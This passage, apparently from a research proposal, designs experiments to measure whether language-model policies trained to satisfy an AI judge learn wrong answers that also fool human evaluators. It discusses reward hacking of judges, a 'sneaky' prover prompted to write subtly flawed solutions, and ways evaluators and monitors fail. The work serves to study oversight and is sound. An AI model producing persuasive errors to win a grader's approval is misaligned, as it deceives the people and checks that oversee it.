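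Evaluators should earn more for accurate verdicts, but some bonuses encourage false confidence. Wen and colleagues paid programmers $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence, $4 for a correct one with 75% confidence, $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong verdict with 75% confidence and $1 for a wrong one with 100%. Someone with no idea whether a program works would earn $2 by admitting it, but guessing would earn an average of $3 with 75% confidence and $5 with 100%. Claiming certainty pays the most on average, however unsure the evaluator is. The researchers, who wanted to discourage people from choosing "unsure", acknowledged that the bonuses didn't reward honest probabilities.

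A fairer payment would be $4 × (1 − (c − x)²), where c is the stated probability that the answer is correct and x is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A person who thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being correct expects $3.25 for saying 75%, but only $3 for saying 50% or 100%. Evaluators should first judge the answer correct or incorrect and then give this probability, so that the main result doesn't depend on how researchers classify people who are unsure.

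### How many judgments to collect

Suppose the underlying false approval rate is 40% for the control and 50% for the judge-trained policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 390 independent judgments of wrong answers for each policy.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people approve more answers than others. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in verdicts comes from differences between people. If it is 0.05 and every evaluator judges 20 wrong answers from one policy, the required number of judgments per policy grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 755.

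At three minutes each, 755 judgments take about 38 hours. Judging answers from four policies takes 151 hours, and adding an equal number of correct answers doubles that to 302. The adversarial policy produces so few correct answers that they have to come from the other three. Wen and colleagues' whole human study took 150 hours. The table shows how quickly the hours increase for smaller effects.

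| False approval rates to distinguish | Judgments of wrong answers per policy, if independent | With 20 per evaluator | Total hours for four policies, with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 97 | 190 | 76 |
| 40% and 50% | 390 | 755 | 302 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,530 | 2,990 | 1,200 |

About 150 people could complete the middle version in two hours each. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. At those rates, the 6,040 verdicts would cost about $9,000 to $18,000. Each set of rewritten wrong answers would add 38 hours of reader time, or 75 hours if matching correct answers were included.

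These numbers are conservative because each evaluator sees a mix of policies. An evaluator who approves almost everything raises the rate for every policy, so the difference between policies hardly changes. Researchers could use the spare capacity to have three people judge each answer, which would reduce the shared errors needed from 755 to about 250. But verdicts on the same answer will also be correlated. If that correlation is 0.3, the 755 judgments are equivalent to about 470 independent ones, which is still more than 390.

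Finding 250 questions that all the policies get wrong could be harder than hiring the evaluators. If all the policies miss the same 30% of questions, researchers need about 830 new questions to find 250 shared errors. Repeated training runs make shared errors harder to find, because very few questions will be missed by every copy of every policy. Researchers can instead group the runs into sets, each with one run of every kind of policy, and look for shared errors only within a set.

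### Analysing the verdicts

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rates before and after training. This allows for differences between evaluators, but not for the chance that a few unusual questions produced the result. A mixed-effects model can allow for both. It estimates the probability that an evaluator approves an answer:

z(probability of approval) = policy effect + d′ for that policy (if the answer is correct) + evaluator effect + question effect

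The evaluator effect is how lenient a person is, and the question effect is how readily people approve answers to that question. The model treats both as random effects because the evaluators and questions are samples from larger groups to which the conclusions should apply. In the leniency example, the policy effect would rise from about −0.25 to 0.25, while d′ would stay at 0.78. The model therefore estimates leniency and sensitivity separately, although its d′ may differ slightly from one calculated from average approval rates.

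The model should also allow training to affect some evaluators more than others, and include an effect for each answer that several people judge. Three training runs are too few to estimate reliably how much runs vary, so the results for each run should appear separately. If people's false approval rate rises in only one of the three, the average could make the effect look more general than it is.

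Researchers should pre-register the study by publishing their plan before they collect any verdicts. The plan should name the main comparison, the rule for choosing checkpoints, how to handle refusals and truncated answers, the reasons for excluding evaluators, and the statistical model. Truncated answers need a rule because one of Wang's judges accepted 97% of the wrong answers that had been cut off at the length limit, and a person would probably reject those answers as unfinished.

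Wang wrote a specification before each stage of the study and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, so that any later change would be detectable. Wang still chose some measures after seeing part of the results, and disclosed this. Human verdicts leave at least as much room for such choices. A researcher who can decide after seeing the results whether "unsure" counts as approval, or which checkpoint to use, can often find an analysis that gives a significant result.

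The plan also needs to state how small an effect would count as no meaningful transfer. With the equivalent of 390 independent judgments per policy, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way. Even if the judge-trained policy and the control had identical false approval rates, the data would be compatible with a rise of 5 points. Researchers would need roughly twice as many judgments to rule out a rise that small, and more still to have a good chance of succeeding.

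## Whether expertise and time protect human evaluators

If the core experiment finds 12 points of transfer among ordinary readers with three minutes per answer, a developer could respond by sending important answers to specialists with more time. This would work if the policy's errors look right only at a glance, but not if training has taught the policy to make errors where even careful checkers don't look. Training still raised false approval among Wen and colleagues' programmers, who had ten minutes per program, but they were students, and nobody repeated the test with professionals who had much more time.

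### Crossing expertise, time and tools

A factorial design tests every combination of several conditions, so researchers can see whether one condition changes the effect of another.

| Factor | Levels | How people get their level |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Lay reader, student of the field, specialist | Recruitment |
| Time per answer | 45 seconds, 3 minutes, 10 minutes, unlimited | Random assignment |
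| Tools | None, search, code execution | Random assignment |

The shortest time limit comes from Kirchner and colleagues, and the next two from Wen and colleagues. In each of the grid's 36 cells, people judge answers from both the judge-trained policy and the ground-truth control.

Researchers can't assign expertise at random, and specialists may also differ from lay readers in age, patience and how much the pay motivates them. Researchers can partly correct for this by recruiting physicists and biologists and having both groups judge answers in both fields, so that each person is a specialist on some questions and an educated outsider on others.

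It is also hard to get evaluators to use unlimited time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, allowed some participants to spend more than the suggested 20 minutes on a question, but few did. People paid per answer have a reason to stop early. When testing the effect of unlimited time, researchers should pay for time as well as accuracy and record how long people spend.

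Detecting that transfer is 10 points smaller in one cell than in another takes about 770 independent judgments of wrong answers per policy in each cell. That is about twice the number needed to detect 10 points of transfer in the core experiment, because the comparison involves four uncertain rates instead of two. The full grid of 36 cells would require about 55,000 judgments.

Pooling judgments across cells makes the design feasible. About 3,100 judgments spread evenly over the grid could show whether transfer is 10 points smaller at the two longer time limits than at the two shorter ones, averaged over expertise and tools. They couldn't show that specialists with unlimited time are protected from being fooled, because each cell would contain only about 43 judgments per policy. Researchers who care most about that cell should collect judgments for it separately. Judging 770 wrong and 770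 correct answers from each policy would take about 1,030 hours at 20 minutes per answer. This is feasible, since Recchia and colleagues' larger experiment involved roughly 1,700 hours of research.

### When the rate falls with time and when it stays flat

The table gives invented false approval rates for the control and for three possible judge-trained policies.

| Time per answer | Control | Judge-trained, effect fades | Judge-trained, effect persists | Judge-trained, rate stays flat |
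|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 50% | 66% | 62% | 53% |
| 3 minutes | 40% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 10 minutes | 28% | 32% | 40% | 52% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 20% | 32% | 51% |

All three policies show 12 points of transfer at three minutes, so an experiment with only that limit couldn't tell them apart. If the effect fades with more time, slower checking is a remedy. If it persists, more time still lowers the false approval rate by 30 points, but it does so for both the judge-trained policy and the control, and the 12 points that training added remain. A researcher who looked only at the judge-trained policy would mistake that drop for protection against the effect of training, so the comparison has to be between policies within each cell.

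If readers with more time are fooled just as often by the trained policy but less often by the control, they are catching ordinary mistakes but not the ones the policy learned to make, and transfer grows from 3 points to 31. If the control's rate were flat too, readers might have stopped checking after three minutes, or they might lack the knowledge to find any kind of error.

Giving evaluators tools can help explain why their rate of false approval doesn't fall when they have more time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between a check that lets a false claim through and a check that the person carries out incorrectly. More time should mostly reduce the second kind of failure. A programmer who runs three easy tests flawlessly will still approve a program that fails only on a fourth test they didn't run, and another hour of easy tests won't help. If false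 approval falls only when people can search or run code, they probably knew what to check but lacked the means.

The choice of scale can also change the conclusion. Suppose specialists approve 5% of the control's errors and 10% of the judge-trained policy's. Transfer is 5 points, less than half of the 12 points among lay readers, but the specialists' approval rate has doubled. On the normal-curve scale used in the core experiment's statistical model, the specialists' shift is slightly larger than the lay readers' (0.36 against 0.30). Researchers should report both scales. The difference in points matters more for estimating harm, because it gives the number of extra errors approved per 100.

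### The precedent of briefly shown images

Vision researchers have tested whether images that fool a model also fool people who have little time to look. These adversarial images contain small changes computed to make an image classifier give the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed such changes against ten vision models at once. They also blurred the models' input to imitate the human eye.

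In the experiment, 38 people saw each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that interrupted further processing. They chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Some images were unaltered, some had the adversarial changes, and some had the same changes turned upside down. The upside-down changes distorted the image just as much but no longer lined up with the picture. They altered the predictions of two models outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the adversarial changes succeeded against those models 57 to 89% of the time.

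People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the upside-down controls. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). In another condition, the picture showed neither of the two options, for example an aeroplane altered so that models would label it a dog. People chose the target label more than half the time, so the changes steered their choices and didn't just degrade the picture.

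Two features of this design carry over to written answers. The upside-down image serves the same purpose as the ground-truth control, since it matches the amount of change but not its direction. The brief exposure also kept people from getting every unaltered image right, so a small effect could be detected. A 45-second limit could do the same for answers that people would judge with almost perfect accuracy if they had more time.

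Elsayed and colleagues believed their changes generally didn't fool people who had no time limit. Later work found that longer viewing weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues repeated the cat-or-dog test without a time limit. People got 13.5% of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls, though the changes were large enough that they may have hidden part of the animal.

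Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with smaller changes, each with about 390 people. Participants looked at two altered versions of a picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In one experiment, the smallest changes shifted each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and people chose as the models predicted 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural network that was not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. The changes therefore influenced people even when they had unlimited time, but much less than they influenced the network.

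Such results depend on the choice of images and response options. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably predict the labels machines would give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this, reporting that agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance when its experiments controlled for the choice of images and labels. Researchers working with text should therefore show people a random sample of the policy's wrong answers, rather than a selection of impressive ones, and offer the same response options in every experimental condition.

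### Who decides which answers are wrong

Elsayed and colleagues treated the original picture's label as correct and relied on unhurried viewers to confirm that the changes hadn't turned a cat into a dog. They pointed out that anyone trying to fool people with no time limit would need a better source of truth than human labels.

The unlimited-time cells could have the same problem. If specialists with unlimited time define which answers are correct, every wrong answer is one they rejected, so their false approval rate is zero regardless of what the policy has learned.

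Using the specialists' verdicts as the answer key distorts the other cells too. Suppose the judge-trained policy and the control each give 100 wrong answers. Specialists approve 20 of the judge-trained policy's and 5 of the control's. Students approve 50 and 40, including all those that fooled the specialists, so true transfer among students is 10 points. Under the specialists' key, only 80 and 95 answers count as wrong, and the students' measured approval rates are 30 of 80 (37.5%) and 35 of 95 (36.8%). Measured transfer falls to 0.7 points because the errors that fooled the specialists are counted as correct.

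A second, independent group of specialists would stop the rate from being exactly zero, but it would still miss errors that fool specialists in general. The truth has to come from somewhere else:

- **Formal proof.** A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, which settles a mathematical claim without anyone's opinion. It settles the final claim but not the policy's informal argument, which may reach a true conclusion by a false step. Experimenters also have to make sure that the formal statement matches the question people see.
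- **Exhaustive tests.** If a program has a limited set of possible inputs, a script can try them all. Ordinary test suites like the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment are only samples.
- **A withheld document.** The experimenters hold a record that settles the question, such as the full results of an experiment, while the judge and the evaluators work from other material. That material has to be sufficient to reach the right answer. Otherwise the experiment repeats the problem of the missing stories.

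*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) also gives a practical argument for formal proof. If a system wrote 100 papers a day and one was flawed, a mathematician would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one.

Expert verdicts are still useful for testing people who know less than the experts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses proofs that models wrote for research problems and that two or three mathematicians refereed. Of the 16 proofs in its final set, 13 were flawed. The referees' verdicts could serve as hidden ground truth for a panel of students, but they can't show whether a flawed proof can fool mathematicians.

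When models help human evaluators, the models' blind spots can enter the answer key. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), trained human judges graded model-written proofs and, after the first several hundred, also saw summaries written by o4-mini. The researchers told o4-mini not to give a verdict, and compared how often its own grades matched the judges' before and after the summaries were introduced. An experiment on false approval needs the same precautions, particularly if the model writing the summaries is related to the model grader used in training.

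### A task with measured expertise

Researchers also need evidence that their specialists know more than their lay readers about the questions in the study. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) provided this with *GPQA*, a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. Random guessing would give 25%.

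Extra time and search therefore did little to help people without the training, at least when they had to find the answer themselves. Checking someone else's answer is a different task. They may notice a contradiction in an argument even when they couldn't have answered the question themselves, but a fluent argument may also persuade them of an error they wouldn't have made alone.

*GPQA* is still partly circular because the specialists who wrote the questions also supplied the answer key. Leaving out answers that the experts later recognized as clear mistakes raises their accuracy to 74%. About a quarter of their answers still conflict with the key, which may be wrong in some of those cases. The 198-question Diamond subset consists mainly of questions that expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong, so the gap between the two groups on Diamond is partly a result of how the questions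 were chosen.

Another problem with Diamond is that leading models now answer nearly all of it correctly. A policy with 95% accuracy would make about 10 errors, far too few for a comparison. A weaker policy would make more errors, but they might be less persuasive than a stronger model's. Even with the full set, every policy would have to get the same 56% of questions wrong to produce the 250 shared errors suggested for the core experiment. New, harder questions are the better choice, and they would also prevent evaluators with a search engine from finding published answers.

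### What studies of specialists have found

Experience helps, but experienced evaluators can still make many errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

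| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a study that used only correct suggestions would not have shown the benefit of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists still misrated more than half of the cases. Their false approval rate might be somewhat lower, because a radiologist can reject a suggestion and choose another wrong rating. The suggestions also came without a persuasive argument, so this experiment measures deference to a machine, not the effect of anything a policy has learned. In the factorial design, deference should also raise approval of the control's errors, so comparing the policy with the control within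 each cell would largely cancel it out.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical training, reports the same pattern more generally. Non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. Seeing a model's reasoning may not help specialists much. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased model response often kept their diagnosis or changed it to a worse one, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The confidence intervals are too wide to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

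### What more time and assistance have done

The most relevant evidence about time comes from Recchia and colleagues. They paid 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The model was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was usually but not always correct. Participants gave a probability for each option before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research.

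Recchia and colleagues found that researching the questions made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Participants who stood to earn an extra $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but final accuracy was 74%, about what people would have achieved by accepting every answer. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing the model's answers averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all of the 106 people who had seen them.

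Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits an existing opinion. A person who finds that one claim in an answer is true may start to trust the rest. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) offers a related reason why longer reading may not help. Its evaluators relied on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which look just as good on a second reading.

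This is evidence against the idea that time alone protects people, but it isn't conclusive. Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to different time limits, and they call for experiments that do. They also measured confidence in an untrained model's answers, which corresponds to the starting rate in the core experiment, not to transfer. Their result suggests adding to the design some evaluators who research the question before they see the policy's answer, because the order may matter more than the time spent.

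In a reanalysis of Bowman and colleagues' data, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They may have done best by relying on their own knowledge where they had it and accepting the model's answer otherwise. If so, expertise protects specialists only when they know something the model doesn't, which happens less often as models improve.

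Assistance can help if it includes reasons to doubt the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems each. Half of the problems came with a wrong answer from a model. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not to solve the problems. Each participant saw one of five kinds of presentation.

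| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report. It differs from their own measure, "false trust", which is the share of approved answers that are wrong. Each cell in the column is based on about 100 verdicts, so differences between cells have a margin of error of about 14 points, and none is firmly established. However, the low rate for arguments on both sides agrees with an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. Participants who first read arguments for both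 options were more accurate when the model was wrong, but no more accurate overall.

Other kinds of help have done less, or have backfired. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), giving ten experts a checklist of common errors didn't help them recognize notably more incorrect answers, probably because they had already found many without it. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested an automated fact-checker whose explanations were as persuasive as those of human experts when it was right. When it was wrong, it made people less accurate, and it could undermine a human fact-check shown beside it. The search condition should therefore exclude AI-generated summaries, because including them would turn it into a test of how persuasive a second model is.

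The subject of the question also matters. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), medicine and biology were among the fields where people gave higher trust scores to wrong answers with persuasive explanations than to correct answers (5.10 against 4.76), as was business (5.07 against 4.56). The difference wasn't significant in physics and engineering. Trust scores aren't the same as approvals, but an experiment that used only mathematics could make expertise look more protective than it is in medicine.

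### Fatigue, learning and debriefing

Fatigue from long checks can cancel the benefit of extra time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts asked to oversee an AI grader began by grading the tests themselves. They disliked the work and, on reflection, preferred to check a subset or skim. Specialists with unlimited time may do the same by their tenth answer. Researchers should keep sessions short and compare early verdicts with late ones. If false approvals in the unlimited-time condition rise during a session, the result reflects the specialists' fatigue.

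People may also learn from feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to resist an assistant that was always wrong. It persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an assistant that was always right. Without feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Withholding feedback, as the core experiment does, therefore keeps the conditions stable. But many specialists eventually find out whether a diagnosis or a program was right, so a separate group should receive feedback to show how much of the transfer it removes.

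The design leaves some participants believing false claims, and the policy that is best at fooling people will mislead the most participants. The consent form in that study told people that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. An experiment with persuasive wrong answers should also give each participant a list of the wrong answers they approved, with the correct answer and the specific false step or invented source for each. Participants should then answer a few of the questions again to check that the correction worked.

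In a study that runs for weeks, as Recchia and colleagues' did, correcting false claims early would give participants feedback, but waiting would leave them misinformed in the meantime. Researchers can finish each participant's medical and legal questions in one day and correct any false claims that evening, then use only harmless subjects such as abstract mathematics in the longer sessions. Specialists need the quickest corrections, since a doctor could act on a false claim when treating a patient the next morning.

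## Whether the gap between judge and human decides the result

Developers choose the judge, but they often can't choose who reads a policy's answers. A judge can differ from human readers in how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, and in which answers it gets wrong. Suppose a judge and a group of readers each accept 30 out of 100 wrong answers, so they are equally good at rejecting errors. If they accept the same 30, a policy that learns to fool the judge will probably fool the readers too. But readers who accept a different 30 will reject the answers that fool the judge.

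Researchers have mostly varied the judge's size, which can change both its ability and how much its errors overlap with people's. This makes it hard to tell which of the two changes produced a result.

### Training a large model to convince a small one

The closest precedent is the prover–verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues ran with GPT-4-family models. A large prover writes solutions to grade-school math problems, and a small verifier scores them. For the solutions to be checkable, the game must be complete, meaning that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. It must also be sound, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can write.

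In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The researchers then freeze it and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that assigns the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. The helpful prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions, and the sneaky prover with wrong ones. The next round starts with fresh copies of both models, but the verifier also learns from solutions that earlier provers wrote, so a trick that worked in one round is likely to fail in the next.

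If a solution scores above its group's average, its reward is the difference when its correctness fits the prover's role, and minus the difference when it doesn't. All other solutions get −1. A wrong solution from the helpful prover that scores 2 points above average therefore gets −2, while a policy trained only on the judge's score would get one of its highest rewards for the same solution. Results for the helpful prover therefore can't show how ordinary judge training affects people.

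### How people judged the helpful solutions

In the main human study, 75 evaluators had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They gave 15,983 verdicts, or about 213 each. The solutions came from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the starting model, and from two checkpoints of a prover rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues assigned the solutions at random and showed each evaluator a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from every source. They excluded four evaluators whose verdicts could not be distinguished from guessing.

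Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they were as good at judging its solutions as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover rewarded only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover rewarded only for correctness.

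Training on correctness alone made solutions harder to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones. The prover, the model that wrote the solutions, had started solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its text became largely unintelligible. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the prover couldn't reliably solve. The ground-truth control in the core experiment is also trained on correctness alone, so researchers should train it for no longer than the judge-trained policy and check that its answers are still readable.

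The main study shows that text written to be clear to a small model can also be clear to people. Its published results combine verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions, so they don't show how often people approved wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, an accuracy of 80% could mean that people approve 80% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones, or 95% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones.

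### The pilot with sneaky solutions

The evidence that wrong solutions became harder to catch comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 evaluators, who had one minute per solution. They correctly labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's solutions at first, but a smaller share in later rounds.

The solutions did become subtler. An early one added 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracted 110 from 150 and got 33. A later one had to find how much paint would cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons to buy from three to four, but the rest of the working was sound. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each wrong solution still scored very low.

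The paper describes its pilot as potentially flawed because the evaluators saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline in their accuracy, or practice could have hidden part of it. The paper's abstract and OpenAI's summary report that the sneaky solutions misled people without mentioning this problem. The adversarial policy in the core experiment is modelled on the sneaky prover, so a pilot study should first confirm that such a policy can fool people.

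If the decline is real, it supports the argument that patching a judge selects for persuasive errors. Each new verifier had learned from earlier tricks, and the solutions that fooled it were harder for people to catch. But the sneaky prover was explicitly prompted to write a logically coherent explanation with a subtle flaw. An ordinary policy gets no such instruction and might find a cruder trick.

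The same pilot included a prover with no assigned role, trained only on the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. This part of the study is the most like ordinary judge training. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between its three rounds, but this is weak evidence because there were only 10 evaluators and the rounds followed the same fixed order. Even a much larger study of this kind couldn't measure transfer, because it would compare trained provers with each other rather than with a ground-truth control.

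### Verifiers that were too small or too large

The game worked when the verifier's pretraining compute (the computation spent on the first and largest stage of training) was between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's. When it was one ten-thousandth of the prover's, training became unstable. One solution repeated phrases about defining useful notations and concepts, then gave 3 × 5 as 190. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round.

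Kirchner and colleagues suspect the smallest verifier was too weak to check the solutions. A verifier as large as the prover may fail because the sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. They also say poorly tuned training settings could be responsible.

These failures don't show whether the gap between judge and policy decides the outcome, because the prover's size stayed the same and the verifier's own ability therefore changed whenever the gap did. The same ambiguity affects Kenton and colleagues' finding that weakening their frozen judge led to faster hacking. That result would be expected whether hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and policy.

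### Separating the judge's ability from its lead over the policy

Wang addressed this by pairing two policies with judges of different sizes. The measure of a judge's ability was its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork, and 1 is perfect. The gap is the judge's lead over the policy:

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

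The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a judge with an AUC of 0.844 and a policy that is right 33% of the time, the gap is the difference between their logits, 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40.

Before running the deciding experiments, Wang chose two comparisons in which the weaker judge had the larger lead over its policy. If a larger lead protects a judge, the weaker judge, shown in the first row of each pair, should resist being fooled for longer.

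| Pair | Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Gap | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.844 | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.873 | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.740 | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.808 | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the judge with the larger lead over the human began to fail sooner and was fooled more often. That judge was also the less able of the two, which seems to have mattered more than its lead.

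The evidence across all 12 combinations of judge and policy is less decisive. The fooled fraction late in training had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the uncertainty is so large that Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The experiment therefore hardly tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is clearly more capable than its judge.

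Ability also leaves a lot unexplained, because judges that look equally accurate on ordinary answers can differ in how often a policy learns to fool them. With the smaller policy, a Qwen judge, a Llama judge and an OLMo judge had nearly the same AUC before training (0.844, 0.842 and 0.829). At a cut-off that accepted 80% of correct answers, each accepted 26 to 29% of wrong ones. After training, their fooled fractions were 0.82, 0.67 and 0.85.

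### What the hacked answers look like

Wang's study had no human subjects, but the answers that fooled the judges resemble ordinary mistakes. Wang and an AI agent read 220 of them, 20 from each of 11 combinations, and the agent classified the first error in each. The error was a wrong plan in 127 answers (for example, a missing step or the wrong operation), an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. The remaining 11 included five correct answers that the automatic checker had misread. Wang and the agent found no strange tokens or magic phrases. In those 11 combinations, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter on average than those that didn't.

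One problem asked how much a man would save in three weeks by buying two chocolates a week at a shop that charges $2 each instead of one that charges $3. The policy used the $3 price for both shops and concluded that he would save nothing. Its multiplication and subtraction were correct, so a reader who didn't check the prices against the question would approve the answer.

These results count against the prediction that training first produces an absurd exploit, at least for small policies and judges working on easy mathematics. Before training, the policies already wrote fluent wrong answers, and the judges accepted some of them. Training made such answers more common. People might still reject them because the problems are easy.

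The judge's ability may also affect which errors survive. Wang gave a Llama model that had not been used in training the answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge had little or no extra success with the Llama model (fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18). For the two larger judges, the figures ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, though correct answers marked as wrong inflate some of them. A better judge may reject the errors that only a weak judge would miss, leaving errors that also fool other judges.

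### Predicting human approval from error overlap

If training mainly makes existing kinds of error more common, researchers can estimate its effect on people in advance. They would collect wrong answers from the untrained policy, get the judge's verdict and a person's verdict on each, and calculate the correlation between the verdicts, phi:

phi = (b − pH × pJ) / √(pH(1 − pH) × pJ(1 − pJ))

Here pH is the share of wrong answers that people approve, pJ is the share that the judge approves, and b is the share that both approve. If the verdicts are unrelated, b equals pH × pJ and phi is 0. If people and the judge tend to approve the same wrong answers, phi is positive.

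Among the errors that the judge approves, people approve a share equal to b divided by pJ. Rearranging the definition of phi gives

human approval of judge-approved errors = pH + phi × √(pH(1 − pH)(1 − pJ)/pJ)

Suppose the policy writes 100 wrong answers, of which people approve 40 and the judge approves 20. If the correlation between their approvals (phi) is 0, people approve 8 of the judge's 20, or 40%, the same as for wrong answers in general. If phi is 0.1, they approve about 10 of the 20 (50%), and if it is 0.3, about 14 (69%). So once a policy writes mainly what the judge approves, even a correlation usually considered weak can greatly increase the share of its wrong answers that people approve.

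The effect also depends on how strict the judge is. If the judge approved 60 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 20, a phi of 0.3 would raise human approval to only 52%. A stricter judge would let fewer errors through, but if phi stayed the same, the errors it approved would be more likely to convince people.

The same reasoning predicts the transfer ratio. Suppose training shifts the policy from errors the judge rejects to errors it approves, without changing how people react to either group, and that the ground-truth control's rate doesn't move. Then

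transfer ratio = phi × √(pH(1 − pH) / (pJ(1 − pJ)))

In the example that introduced the ratio, the judge's rate rose from 20% to 80% and the human rate from 40% to 52%, giving a ratio of 0.2. Selection alone would produce that ratio if phi were about 0.16.

### Measuring overlap within each question

The formula can mislead if researchers pool answers to easy and hard questions. Suppose half of the wrong answers are to hard questions, where people approve 60% and the judge approves 35%. The other half are to easy questions, where people approve 20% and the judge approves 5%. Within each half, whether the judge approves an answer is unrelated to whether people do. Overall, people approve 40% and the judge approves 20%, as before, but phi is 0.15 because both approve more wrong answers to hard questions. The formula then predicts that people will approve 55% of the wrong answers that the judge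 approves.

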